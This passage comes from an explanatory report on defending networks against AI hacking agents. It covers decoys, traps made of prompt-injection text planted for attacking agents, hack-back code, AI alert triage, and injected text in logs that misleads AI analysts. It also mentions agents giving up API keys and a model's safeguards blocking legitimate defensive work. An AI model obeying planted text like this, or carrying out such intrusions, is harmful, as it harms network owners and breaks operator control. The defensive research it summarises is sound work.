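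The same alert is far more useful on a machine where no agent should be running, such as a domain controller or an engineering workstation at a power station. A small team could start there and investigate every alert. On developers' laptops, the team first needs a way to recognise approved agents, for instance by giving each one its own credentials.

Public websites face a similar problem, because customers now send agents to shop and fill in forms. *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) collects identifying traces from web agents at three levels: how they set up an encrypted connection, how they request pages and how they use the browser. These traces might show which company's agent a visitor is using, but they wouldn't show whether the user wants to buy something or break in.

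Accuracy is also hard to measure in the field, because attackers rarely confirm which model they used. Pasquini and colleagues put a few of their decoys on the internet and recorded real attacks. In one case they identified DeepSeek V4.1 running in DeepSeek's own harness, although neither had been in their experiments. This is encouraging evidence that the method works outside the laboratory, but it gives no accuracy rate. Investigators occasionally get a clear answer by luck. Palo Alto Networks, for example, identified both the model and the harness from session logs and settings that an attacker had left exposed.

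Correctly identifying an attacker's software does not identify the attacker. Suppose two intrusions involve the same model and harness, and each group of attackers always uses one combination. If a third of all groups use this one, the match only about triples the odds that the same group was responsible for both intrusions. If only one group in 200 uses it, the odds rise by a factor of 200, which would be a strong lead. But a method that is wrong one time in ten will produce some of these rare matches by mistake, so investigators would still want other evidence, such as a shared server or stolen key, before connecting the two cases.

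## Setting decoys and traps for AI agents

On a developer's laptop, even a perfect agent detector can't distinguish an attacker's agent from an approved one. A decoy largely avoids that problem because no person, script or agent has a legitimate reason to access it. A honeypot is a decoy system, such as a server that holds nothing of value. A honeytoken is a decoy credential or record, such as a password that unlocks nothing and triggers an alert when tried.

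Suppose a company plants 50 decoys, and something innocent touches one of them about once a week. If a real intruder touches one once a month, the team has only about five alerts a month to investigate, and about one in five is real. Few detection rules based on ordinary activity perform nearly as well.

Most harmless contact with decoys comes from automated tools. Vulnerability scanners and inventory software contact every address on a network, including the decoys. A secret scanner that tests the keys it finds will also test honeytokens, as will hired penetration testers. The team can exempt these tools, but only for the contact they need to make. For example, a network scanner may connect to a decoy server, but it doesn't need to guess passwords there. If it tries to, an intruder may have taken it over.

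A company's own AI agents are harder to exempt because their behaviour is less predictable. *Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026), a small laboratory study, describes a legitimate agent that already had the correct key in its instructions but still fetched a debugging page, used the "leaked" key it found there instead, and lost its access. Ghifiardi therefore advises treating bait use as strong but not conclusive evidence, and choosing responses that are easy to reverse. The blocks in the study lasted 15 minutes.

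### The Palisade honeypot

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, began using decoys to look for AI intruders in October 2024. In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2024) describe modifying Cowrie, a free program that imitates a server accepting remote commands over the SSH protocol. They ran it on ten internet addresses and gave some of them sensitive-looking domain names. They also planted instructions for language models in the login message, the output of common commands, and files.

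The planted text asked for something a fixed script couldn't do, such as running a made-up command with the name of the first US president. If a visitor obeyed, the server asked it to reveal its original instructions. The researchers also timed the answers. In their own trials, agents running GPT-4o typically answered within 1.7 seconds, while people needed several seconds to read and type.

Neither test works alone. A curious person might obey the planted text, and most ordinary bots also respond within 1.7 seconds. Only an agent should pass both tests:

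| Visitor | Obeys the planted text | Answers within 1.7 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed script | No | Usually |
| Person | Possibly | No |
| AI agent | Often | Usually |

In about three months the decoys recorded 8,130,731 attempts. Eight of these, about one in a million, looked like possible agents. One visitor followed the instructions in the text with a median response time of 1.7 seconds. Another also followed them but often took more than ten seconds between commands, which suggests a person. Dropzone AI, a security company, gives a later count of 12.4 million interactions, including nine that stood out and three confirmed agents.

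These counts are probably too low, because an agent that ignored the planted text would look like a script. The time limit also suits GPT-4o better than newer models. Under that limit, the Kimi K3 agent that took nine seconds to write a new note for a decoy would have looked like a person.

### What decoys recorded in 2026

The best recent case comes from MadPot, a network of tens of thousands of decoys that Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs. AWS set up one decoy as a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server, which connects AI models to outside tools and data. Faisal (2026), in *AWS Caught an AI Agent Running a 94-Step Hack in 12.7 Minutes*, reports that a visitor read the descriptions of the server's tools and, within 348 milliseconds, picked the one that returned cloud credentials. Within ten seconds it had tested the fake credentials and opened a second connection. It then created scheduled jobs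 to keep its access and mapped the cloud account's storage and users.

Antipov (2026), in *Профессия хакера тоже под угрозой автоматизации*, calls the visitor only a probable AI intruder. It chose its tool quickly for a large language model, so that step may have been scripted. But it averaged one action every eight seconds, which fits a model's pace better than a script's. Its response to failure is better evidence of an agent than its speed. It tried five ways to move the test data, changing method as soon as one failed, according to 林 (2026), in *AWS誘捕系統實測 AI Agent不到13分鐘狂飆94項入侵指令*.

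林 also reports that attempted attacks on AWS decoys that imitate AI software rose from about 689,000 in the first quarter of 2026 to 6.2 million in the third. The median time before such an attack reached a new decoy fell from 19.5 hours in 2024 to 107 minutes. These figures count attacks on AI software, many of which may have come from ordinary scripts rather than AI agents.

Smaller deployments show the same growth. In November 2025, mbgsec's *What GreyNoise Learned from Deploying MCP Honeypots* reported that the security company GreyNoise had seen no attacks aimed specifically at MCP. OffSeq's *AI-Native security platform* reported that about 1,000 sources reached another decoy MCP server between May and July 2026, and 24 exploited it. The intruders used the server's tools 39 times in May and 877 times by mid-July.

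Defenders could easily mistake a script for an AI agent. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes someone who stole 53 honeytokens, in this case fake AWS credentials, in six days and tried to use them on Amazon's AI service within ten seconds of each theft. The FBI lists immediate use of new credentials as one sign of an agent, but here a single script did everything, and the honeytokens still raised the alarm.

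None of these counts measure what share of attackers use AI. Mittelsteadt and colleagues want organisations that already run honeypots to start collecting data on agents. They also want governments and philanthropists to fund research into better designs.

### Traps that exploit how models work

Planted text, which Palisade used to detect agents, can also disrupt them. In late 2024, *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese) proposed a system called Mantis. According to *Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026), Mantis lures an agent to a vulnerable-looking decoy and hides instructions in the decoy's replies. These instructions make the agent disrupt its own work or open a connection that gives the defender control of the attacker's machine.

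*Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025) added 15 techniques, most of which need no planted instructions. The techniques exploit models' biases, their limited memory and the way they split text into tokens. Some hide real systems behind misleading information, and others trap an agent in a loop. The researchers protected all 11 practice machines from the AI agents they tested, and released CHeaT, a tool that inserts the traps automatically.

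Newer models seem to get past traps of both kinds. In *AgentSnare*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) planted 13 fixed traps modelled on this earlier work, then attacked 15 vulnerable web applications with Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, MiniMax M3 and GLM-5.3. This gave 60 pairs of model and application, with three tries for each pair.

| Defence | Real targets exploited, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| None | 29 |
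| 13 fixed traps | 29 |
| Cowrie | 19 |
| HoneyLLMd, a decoy whose replies a language model writes | 13 |
| AgentSnare | 0 |

The agents ignored six of the fixed traps because those traps were unrelated to what they were investigating. They stopped pursuing another five after one or two checks, and worked around the last two while continuing an attack that was already succeeding.

AgentSnare, the researchers' own system, builds its decoy while the agent explores. It advertises a fake maintenance login where penetration testers usually look. Once the agent signs in, a small language model writes each file or record when the agent first requests it. A separate program records every invented fact, so if a settings file mentions a database, the agent can later find that database and use the password from the file. On average, the agents directed half of their actions at the decoy.

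The real applications stayed vulnerable and reachable throughout. AgentSnare's perfect score therefore depended on the agents using all 200 of their allowed actions elsewhere, and an attacker allowed more actions might return to the real target.

Wang, Yu and Sun (2026), in *AgentTrap*, had less success with a related idea. Their decoy shows stronger signs of a flaw as the agent keeps probing, then prompts it for its API key, the credential it uses to reach its model. They tested eight agents with two models each, three times per combination. The agents broke into the real target in 46 of 48 runs without a defence and in 38 of 48 with AgentTrap. In nine runs, the agent revealed a key.

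All nine involved two agents, CAI and PentestAgent, running on DeepSeek models. Three other agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5, which identified the request as an attempt to steal a credential and refused it. PentAGI, one of the frameworks in CISA's alert, also ran on DeepSeek but never revealed a key, and it broke into the real target every time.

### Moving the attacker to a copy

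A decoy that only distracts an agent leaves the real system exposed. Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, combined decoys with a router that takes the real system out of reach:

1. Before any attack, Claude Opus 4.8 reads the application's source code and predicts up to ten places where an attacker might strike.
2. It designs fake pages and credentials to put in the attacker's way.
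3. The router watches each visitor. If one touches the bait or sends an attack to a predicted place, the router marks it as an attacker.
4. The router sends all of that visitor's later requests to an isolated copy of the application, which holds fake secrets.

The researchers tested the system against ARTEX itself, running on a DeepSeek model. ARTEX compromised 20 of 40 undefended applications, but none in the 31 valid runs with the defence. On 20 new applications, the defence cut its successes from 15 to zero. Claude Opus 4.8 still compromised five of 40 defended applications, down from 26 without the defence, even though the researchers had developed the defence using those applications and that attacker.

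In about half of the defended ARTEX runs, the attack worked, but only on the copy. The defence can therefore protect an application with a flaw that nobody has found or patched. The router typically identified ARTEX within six requests, or less than half a minute, and planning cost about $2 per application.

The researchers didn't test whether simply blocking the same visitors would have worked as well. Each attacker also had its own channel to the application, so the router never had to recognise one that returned from a new address, which an intruder could easily do by using proxies. A company would need both questions answered before it could rely on this method.

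Mistakes would also affect customers, because a customer the router wrongly marked as an attacker would be using a fake application. In 117 runs, the router never marked an automated visitor that followed ordinary links, but this visitor did not log in, search or upload anything.

### Agents that recognise decoys

An attacker can respond by teaching its agent to look for decoys. *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent running OpenAI's o3-mini, equipped with detection tools, on 20 machines, eight of them decoys. Before the agent broke in, the tools identified half of the decoys and did not reject any real machine. In a separate test after entry, they identified all eight, which cut the average cost of entering a decoy from 50 cents to 4 cents.

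The perfect score after entry depended on the set-up, in which the decoys blocked outgoing connections and the real machines did not. Defenders can remove that clue by restricting outgoing traffic on real servers, which also makes exfiltration harder.

Cordeiro and colleagues found that agents need very little help to recognise common decoys. Their agents identified 19% of decoys without guidance and 97% after the researchers explained the known signs. For industrial decoys, the figure rose from 11% to 97%. The agents saw nearly the same evidence with and without the explanation, so the improvement came from the explanation itself. An attacker can easily add one to an agent's instructions.

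The decoys in that study were popular free programs whose quirks researchers have documented for years. AgentSnare, which generates its content as it runs, performed better. Wang, Zhao and colleagues tested it against an agent using Rouxii's methods, and the agent exploited none of the 15 applications, compared with three with no defence.

Recognising one trap doesn't always make an agent more careful about the next. In tests by Roh and colleagues, ARTEX reported a planted secret as genuine on 30 of 120 tasks, and in five of those reports it called something else a decoy. *Hacking the Hackers* (2026), a paper from the security company Horizon3.ai, summarises a larger study by Prinos, Brush and Denton. They collected 10,962 decisions from 21 models, compared them with those of 47 human attackers, and concluded that deception still works on AI, though for different reasons than on humans.

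Defenders can also exploit an agent's caution. Tracebit (2026), which sells decoys, planted a fake security report that labelled real targets as traps, and agents abandoned those targets. When Tracebit combined several kinds of deception, OpenAI's Astra model worked for an average of 81 minutes instead of nine and reached 1.1 objectives per run instead of 2.4.

A delay of that size could give defenders time to remove an attacker before it finishes. If they take an hour on average to remove an intruder, then by Lohn's formula, slowing the attacker from nine minutes to 81 cuts its chance of finishing first from 86% to 26%. The real benefit would be smaller, because Tracebit's times include work the agent did after it had reached an objective.

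### Striking back

Some traps attack the attacker's computer. *ARTEX Honeypots* (David, 2026) describes ArtexPot, seven decoys from the security company NebuSec that exploit the way ARTEX opens whatever a target sends back. In laboratory tests, six of them ran NebuSec's code inside ARTEX's own container in 33 of 36 runs, and the seventh did so in all eight of its runs. The decoys needed no planted prompts, so a model that is better at rejecting such prompts wouldn't necessarily be safe from them.

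Pasquini and colleagues consider such methods a form of hacking back and say they are "not generally applicable". The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and Britain's Computer Misuse Act both make it a crime to access a computer without authorisation, with no exception for victims. A bill introduced in Congress in 2017 would have given American companies some protection, but it did not pass.

The computer that a company strikes may also belong to someone innocent. Attackers rent servers, hijack other victims' machines and send traffic through home internet connections. Penetration testers use ARTEX too, so the defender's code might run on a computer that belongs to a tester the company hired and that holds other clients' data. The code could also destroy evidence that the police need.

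The safest traps act only on the defender's own systems, by serving fake data, slowing replies, moving a visitor to a copy of the system or raising an alert. Planted instructions are legally less clear because they change what software does on someone else's computer. Telling an agent to stop is easier to justify than telling it to delete files. If an agent reveals an API key, the defender can report the key to the model's provider, but using it would mean entering another person's account. A company should take legal advice before setting any trap that reaches beyond its own network.

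### A placement plan for a mid-sized operator

Where a decoy is placed matters more than how elaborate it is. In Ghifiardi's first test, a small model found a real key on a debugging page and stole the records without touching the nearby decoys. Ghifiardi then replaced the real key with a honeytoken, and a different small model used it in 19 of 20 sessions.

The model stole the records in all 20 sessions with the leaked key and in none where the key had been removed, whether or not there was a decoy honeytoken. In that test, the decoy provided a warning and a way to identify the intruder, but no extra protection. A company should therefore fix known weaknesses first, and place decoys where an intruder would look.

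A regional water company with a few hundred computers might start with these five kinds of decoy:

| Place | Decoy | Alert when | Likely false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private program code | A fake cloud key in a settings file | Anyone tries the key | A secret scanner |
| Password vault | Fake administrator passwords | Anyone tries one | Software that tests stored passwords |
| Account directory | An unused account with a tempting name and no rights | Anyone tries to sign in | A password audit |
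| Each network segment | One server that resembles its neighbours | Anyone tries to sign in or open a file | A vulnerability scanner |
| Plant network | A spare controller connected to no equipment | Any machine connects | Software that searches for controllers |

Fake keys and passwords are the first decoys to set up because they are cheap and need little maintenance. Each location should have its own key or password, so that an alert shows where the attacker has been. The fake keys should go in private code because attackers constantly collect keys from public files, and an alert from a key found there reveals little about the company's own network.

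A few decoys can catch an intruder who tries many targets but easily miss one who tries only a few. If a vault holds 40 real passwords and ten fake ones, an intruder who tries one at random has a 20% chance of setting off an alert. Trying five raises the chance to 69%, and trying all 50 guarantees an alert. One decoy server among 50 machines will catch an agent that tries to sign in to all of them, but has only a 10% chance of catching one that picks five at random.

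The team can connect the clearest alerts to an automatic block. In one of Ghifiardi's tests, a login to a decoy triggered a block that cut off the attacker within 303 milliseconds, while a legitimate user completed all 100 requests. In *We asked an AI to attack an Active Directory lab*, Schoenhentz (2026) reports that a decoy from the vendor Trapster, connected to a firewall, blocked an AI agent at its first scan. Blocking on a scan alone is riskier, because it could also cut off the company's own scanner.

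The team should regularly check that each decoy answers a full request and that its alert arrives. Cordeiro and colleagues found that an attacker could disable one industrial decoy while its ports still appeared open and its log showed nothing. The team should also isolate decoys from real systems, so that an intruder who takes one over can't use it to reach them.

In a plant, a real spare controller is harder to recognise as a decoy than a program that imitates a controller. It also catches an intruder who tries one controller address after another. Engineers need to know which controller is the decoy so that nobody tries to operate a pump through it in an emergency. The list of decoys should stay off the network, because an intruder who found it could avoid them all.

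## Using AI to sort alerts and investigate

Decoys might produce a handful of alerts a month, but a company's other detection rules can produce thousands a day. *CORTEX* (2025), which describes an AI system for sorting alerts, reports that many security operations centres receive tens of thousands a day. It cites research in which nearly 99% of alerts were false, and industry estimates of 40% to 45%. An analyst has to triage each alert, which means finding out what happened and then either closing the alert or escalating it for a full investigation.

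In the earlier example of a team that needed 195 minutes to stop an intruder, the alert spent 90 of those minutes in a queue. Software that starts on every alert immediately would cut the time to about 105 minutes, enough to stop a three-hour intrusion with more than an hour left. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect autonomous attacks to produce even more alerts, and they want the companies that make the most capable models to develop and test triage tools with defenders.

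### One alert from start to finish

Suppose that a water company's billing application signs in from an unfamiliar network at 2:10 a.m. and tries to read the company's password store. This sets off the application rule described earlier. The triage system is a language model in a harness that lets it search the SIEM and a few other records. It might handle the alert like this:

1. **Gather context.** The system looks up the application in the company's inventory. The application belongs to the finance team and always runs on the same two servers. Nobody has a work order for that night.
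2. **Query the logs.** It searches for other activity from the unfamiliar address, then for anything else the application has done. It finds four failed requests to the password store and one that succeeded.
3. **Build a timeline.** The sign-in came at 2:10:05, the first failed request 15 seconds later and the successful one at 2:10:48.
4. **Give a verdict with evidence.** The system reports a probable stolen credential and links each step to a log entry. It adds that the log showing which passwords were read hasn't arrived yet.
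5. **Escalate.** It pages the analyst on call and recommends revoking the application's key.

The analyst can check the linked entries in a few minutes and decide. (Letting the software revoke the key without approval is a question of containment.)

If the finance team had a work order to move the application to a new data centre that night, the system could have closed the alert instead. It would first have to check that the address belonged to that data centre, since an intruder might strike during the move.

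Many systems divide this work among several agents. In CORTEX, one agent chooses the procedure, others collect the evidence, and another reaches the verdict. A fixed procedure seems to help. *Benchmarking LLM-Assisted Blue Teaming via Standardized Threat Hunting* (2025) tested models on 30 kinds of task and found that they did better with a set sequence of steps than with open-ended reasoning.

### Benchmark results

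Language models investigate well when told what to look for, and much worse when they have to find it themselves. At the easy end, *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) asked models 31 questions about two incidents from a public training exercise. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) also asked questions, about 25 incidents, but reworded them to remove hints. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) gave models short stretches of logs to judge. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) gave them a single alert and a SIEM to search. The hardest test, *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026), gave them only a database of up to 135,000 raw Windows events.

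| Test | The model starts with | Best result | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kassianik and colleagues | Questions about an incident | 93.9% of points | Searches on after missing the key clue |
| Jajodia and colleagues | Reworded questions and evidence files | 81.7% of questions, 8 of 25 incidents solved fully | One missed file spoils later answers |
| Anand and colleagues | Short stretches of logs | All 5 attacks found, 8% of harmless stretches flagged | Distrusts odd names and heavy activity |
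| Tsegai and colleagues | One alert | 60% of attack alerts caught with common designs, 97% with a new one | Treats an empty search as a sign of innocence |
| Chona and colleagues | Raw logs | 3.8% of malicious events found | Misses whole types of attack |

The comparison is rough because the tests used different models. All of them are older than the two that solved the Zero Energy range, so current models would probably score higher.

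The top score also partly reflects memory. Claude Opus 4.8 earned 93.9% of the points with the logs but 50% from the questions alone, probably because its training data included answers to this old exercise. GPT-5.6 Terra's score is better evidence of skill, since it earned 92.1% with the logs and only 18.4% without them.

The lowest score is less bad than it looks, because the models had to mark every malicious event, which is more than a defender needs. If an intrusion leaves 100 malicious events, finding four is enough to start an investigation, as long as the model doesn't also flag hundreds of innocent events.

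False alarm rates vary widely between models. In the data behind the table's third row, all five models found every attack, but Gemini 2.5 Pro also flagged 80% of the harmless stretches. None of the models found more than seven of the 19 cases of lateral movement (spread through a network), which is the agent activity defenders most need to interrupt.

Results also vary between networks. In *HIDBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.98 on one set of logs and 0.28 on another, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. A published score is therefore a poor guide to how well a tool will work on a company's own network, and the company has to test it on its own logs.

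### Why triage agents close real attacks

Tsegai and colleagues replayed four days of recorded activity through a live SIEM and gave 1,247 of the resulting alerts to GPT-4.1. Of these, 225 came from an attack. They tried five common designs, ranging from a single quick look to repeated investigations with a vote. The quick look did best but missed 40.4% of the attack alerts. The design that used the most tokens, more than six times as many as the quick look, missed 70.2%.

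Many of the mistakes followed empty searches. One design closed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches found nothing, but only 30.3% when they found at least one record. An empty result may only mean that the model searched the wrong machine or the wrong hour.

In the two designs that asked the model to review its own verdict, the review corrected 41 wrong decisions but changed 211 right ones to wrong ones. The designs also searched no harder before closing an alert than before escalating it, even though a closed alert, unlike an escalated one, usually gets no second look.

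The researchers built a system called AIDA to avoid these errors. One agent plans the investigation and commits to a verdict, while another runs the searches. A third agent, which can't see the first one's reasoning, challenges the verdict. A fourth acts as judge and can demand more evidence. The judge closes an alert only if there is positive evidence that the activity was harmless or the search has been thorough. It corrected 31 wrong verdicts without making any correct ones wrong.

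AIDA missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and wrongly escalated about a dozen harmless ones. It worked almost as well with Qwen3.5 9B, a small model that a company could run on its own computers, so the company could keep its logs in-house.

However, 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two rules about web-server errors, and neither rule fired on innocent activity in this data. A filter that escalated those two kinds of alert and closed everything else would have beaten AIDA. Nearly all the attack alerts concerned website scans, which a busy analyst might reasonably close. The test therefore shows how triage agents go wrong, but it provides little evidence of how often they would miss a stolen credential.

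If AIDA's error rates held elsewhere, analysts would have far less work. The company in the base-rate example had 10,000 false alerts and ten true ones a day, enough work for more than 200 analysts. AIDA would pass on about 120 of the false alerts and nearly all of the true ones, which three analysts could handle. The best of the common designs would miss four of the ten attacks.

### Analysts with AI, and vendors' claims

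These benchmarks test software working alone, but most companies will want to know whether it helps their analysts. Microsoft reported in 2024 that experienced analysts in its own trial were 22% faster and 7% more accurate with its Security Copilot assistant. Anand and colleagues cite two studies that found AI assistance benefited incident responders but had limitations that depended on the model.

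Even if Microsoft's figure is right, a faster analyst would save at most 9 of the 195 minutes in the earlier example, far less than removing the queue would.

A trial of an AI assistant should also include cases in which the assistant is wrong. An analyst who trusts a confidently worded summary may check less than one who starts from the logs, and averaging results over mostly correct summaries would hide the effect.

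Vendors' figures depend heavily on what they choose to measure. Simbian, the company behind the raw-log test, sells AI for SOCs. In SecurityInfoWatch's *Simbian launches new security benchmark with AI SOC LLM Leaderboard*, the company says leading models completed 61% to 67% of alert-investigation tasks. For the raw-log benchmark, MSSP Alert's *New Simbian benchmark shows cyber defense limits of AI models* gives Claude Opus 4.6 an average success rate of 46%, while the paper reports that it identified 3.8% of malicious events. The 46% and 3.8% presumably measure different things, but a buyer who saw only the first would think the model far more capable than one who saw only the second.

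*Defending against ARTEX with Microsoft Perception* (Pulapaka, 2026) advertises a Microsoft product that goes beyond triage, turning one article about a threat into exposure checks, detection rules and a prioritised list of fixes. This could save a small team hours after each new warning. Before buying, the team can test the claim by giving the product an advisory the team has already handled by hand, then counting the exposures the product misses and the false alerts its rules raise on a month of old logs.

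### The asymmetry between attackers and defenders

Attackers let their agents run with little supervision, but few defenders dare to do the same. In the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically*, Dave Chismon, the agency's chief technology officer for architecture, argues that defenders can't use AI the way attackers can. Martin (2026) explains why in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. An attacker's software can check whether it has succeeded, because an exploit either works or fails. Defenders often have no such signal, since a night without alerts may mean either that nobody attacked or that nobody noticed an attack.

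Mistakes also do more harm to defenders than to attackers. An attacker loses almost nothing when an exploit fails, but a bad firewall rule can stop a company's business, so a person has to weigh each defensive action and take responsibility for it. Chismon writes that some directors would see little difference between an attack and a botched defence that causes the same outage.

Kassianik and colleagues' results give this argument some support. When they let Claude Opus 4.8 spend more than $0.80 on a task, its score rose by 18.8 percentage points on hacking puzzles but by only 2.6 on investigations, so extra computing seems to help attackers more than defenders. But the model had already earned 91% of the points on investigations, which left little room to improve. GPT-5.5 showed the opposite pattern, gaining 2.6 points on the puzzles and 6.9 on investigations.

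Other British officials are more hopeful. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, which introduces a post written with the NCSC, discusses how AI could bring "game-changing improvements" for defenders. In Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams*, Paul Chichester of the NCSC reminds defenders that "attackers aren't omnipotent".

The best argument for the defenders' side is that they know their own networks and can prepare. They have the inventory, the settings and months of normal traffic data, while an intruder has to discover all this through requests that may set off an alarm. Some defensive work also has a clear measure of success. For example, a team can run a new detection rule over last month's logs and count the alerts, or check whether an AI-written patch passes the program's tests.

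This knowledge helps an AI only if someone has written it down. In the billing example, the verdict depended on an accurate inventory and work orders. Many owners of internet-connected controllers don't know the connection exists. At such a company, the defender's agent would start with little more information than the intruder's. Keeping good records may therefore improve AI triage more than buying a better model.

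Chismon's argument is strong for actions that change a system but weaker for investigation. A mistaken log search breaks nothing, so defenders can let an agent run thousands of searches. He advises starting with low-risk uses, such as having AI summarise threat intelligence for analysts. For riskier uses, the NCSC suggests considering the automation's reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility.

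Closing an alert changes no settings, but it does worse on that test than it might seem to, because the alert may concern a critical system and the closure is in practice final if nobody looks again. A company can make closures more reversible by having the software reopen closed alerts whenever a new one involves the same account or address.

Chismon doesn't think agentic defence is ready to be relied on, and tells organisations to keep improving their security "the traditional way" in the meantime. Britain is nevertheless investing in it. The NCSC's *Cyber Shield* (2026) presents a national programme to build agentic detection, analysis and response. Computer Weekly reports that the NCSC imagines attacking and defending agents working together to find and fix weaknesses, possibly without human intervention.

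### Text planted in logs

Unlike older detection software, a language model that reads logs is vulnerable to prompt injection. Logs contain text that attackers chose, such as the usernames they tried and the web addresses they requested. ARTEX users already put words such as "authorized" in the labels their programs send to websites, and a model might treat those words as true.

In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) used GPT-4o-mini as the analyst and gave it 120 malicious log entries in each test. Direct orders in the entries to ignore its instructions never made the model label an attack harmless. Text that claimed to come from someone in authority succeeded 68% of the time. The success rate fell to 15% when the researchers marked each field as untrusted data.

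Summaries were much easier to corrupt. One kind of planted text corrupted 96% of them without defences and 27% with the defence that worked best against it. The corrupted summaries usually left out the attack or played it down without calling it harmless, so software that checks only for a false "benign" label would miss nearly all of them. The advice to start with summaries is therefore fairly safe to follow for threat intelligence, because attackers write little of it, but a summary of raw logs can mislead the analyst who acts on it.

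Across all the tests, planted text succeeded 26.6% of the time without defences and 11.8% with the strongest set. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, and newer models may resist better. An intruder also usually has to fool the model more than once. If an intrusion sets off three alerts and the text has an independent 12% chance of working on each, it will work on all three only 0.2% of the time. But if the model falls for the same trick either every time or never, the chance stays at 12%.

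Planted text can do more damage when the AI is allowed to make changes. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, in *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, studied agents that read a system's logs and performance data and then repair faults. Schneier on Security's *Subverting AIOps Systems Through Poisoned Input Data* (2025) describes an example in which an attacker uses false data to trick an agent into replacing a program with an older, vulnerable version, which gives the attacker a way in.

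*Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) points out that decoys add to this risk. A company that uses AI to investigate its decoys invites attackers to write text that its AI will read.

### Safeguards for the AI analyst

A triage agent is also a valuable target because it can read logs from every part of the company. An intruder who controlled it could learn what the team had noticed and close the alerts about the intrusion. The agent's account therefore needs narrow permissions, like any other machine identity, and should be able to change only the status of an alert. It doesn't need open internet access, which an intruder could use to send out whatever the agent has read.

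The company can also clean the logs before the model reads them. A filter designed for the structure of each log can keep the time, account and result of a request and remove free text that an outsider wrote. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that this kind of filter blocked the attacks on IT-repair agents without hurting the agents' normal performance. The analyst should still be able to see the original text, because it may contain evidence.

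Pandey and Bhujang recommend that a model cite the specific fields it relied on whenever it judges an alert harmless. Ordinary software can then check that those fields exist and that an attacker couldn't have written them. A work order from the company's own records would count as evidence, but a reassuring label in a web request would not. They also want people to make the final decision on severe alerts.

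Investigations that don't finish should also go to a person. In Kassianik and colleagues' tests, Claude Fable 5's safeguards interfered with five of 93 runs of the defensive exercise, even though the work was legitimate. A triage system should keep an alert open after a refusal, a failed search or a timeout.

Finally, the team has to find out how many attacks the AI misses. It can do this by mixing in test alerts from known attacks, some with planted text. If the AI misses one attack in five, 50 such alerts will almost certainly reveal the problem. This works much better than rereading a random sample of closed alerts, because real attacks are so rare. If the AI closes 10,000 alerts a day and one of them is a real attack, an analyst who rereads 100 of them has a 1% chance of finding it. The team should keep replacing the test alerts with ones based on recent intrusions, because results on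 old attacks don't show whether the AI recognises new ones.

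## Containing an intrusion at machine speed

When the thief signed in as the water company's billing application, the triage system had evidence of a stolen key within a minute. It then paged an analyst, who had to wake up, read the evidence and revoke the key. The agent in Microsoft's GitHub case needed about five minutes to start copying a vault, so the analyst would probably have been too late. Software has to take the first step to contain an attack this fast.

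### Five containment actions

Defenders usually start with the action that disturbs the fewest people and move on to broader ones if the intruder is still active.

| Action | What it stops | What it misses | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| End sessions | An intruder who is signed in | The stolen password or key still works | The user signs in again, in seconds |
| Revoke credentials | New sign-ins with the stolen password or key | Other credentials and planted programs | Issue a new one, which takes minutes for a person but can take hours for a key that several servers share |
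| Isolate the machine | Spread to and from that machine | Access through the cloud or other machines | Reconnect it, in minutes |
| Cut outgoing traffic | Exfiltration and contact with the attacker's server | Spread inside the network | Remove the firewall rule, then repeat any failed transfers |
| Close a segment | Spread between parts of the network | Spread inside the segment | Reopen the boundary, then restart services that lost their connections |

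Software should end the agent's session and revoke its key almost simultaneously. If it only ends the session, an agent that still has the key can sign in again within seconds. If it only revokes the key, a token issued earlier may keep working for up to an hour. The FBI suggests testing this by opening a session with a practice account, disabling the account, and checking that the session ends while other users can keep working. Companies that rely on an outside provider should ask whether disabling an account ends its sessions in every application.

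EDR software can usually isolate a machine while keeping one connection open to the security team, who can then investigate and reconnect it remotely. Appliances and controllers that can't run EDR have to be cut off at a switch or firewall. Isolating office machines would have done little against a cloud campaign like Storm-0940's.

Cutting traffic works well against a framework like ARTEX, which sends its commands from the attacker's server. If the victim blocks traffic to and from that server, the agent has to find another way in. But malware that the agent has already planted may keep running on its own.

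### Official advice on automatic response

In its notice of 5 December, the FBI recommends automating core containment actions, such as revoking compromised credentials and isolating affected systems. Staff would then review what happened and decide what else to do. The reason, according to Cisco Talos, is that the frameworks can work too fast for people to identify, assess and disrupt an attack in time.

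CISA's alert emphasises preparation more. It tells organisations to designate people who may carry out preapproved and tested containment actions, and to rehearse written plans for an attack on a public-facing system, a compromised identity, abuse of an API's permissions, and an exposed secret.

The FBI is also promoting fast containment through Countershift, a 90-day campaign launched on 30 November. Otto (2026) reports in *FBI’s Countershift cyber campaign focuses on thwarting attackers’ use of AI tools* that the launch followed breaches at the CIA, the US Treasury and the College Board, all of which have been linked to ARTEX. The campaign involves all 55 FBI field offices and is open to any organisation, according to Constantin (2026) in *FBI Countershift runs 90 days across all 55 field offices*. The first of its six recommended actions is to "defend at machine speed".

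The campaign's guide to that first action is more cautious than the December notice. It divides responses into three groups:

- protections that act automatically when set conditions are met;
- actions that the on-call responder may take without asking, such as disabling an account;
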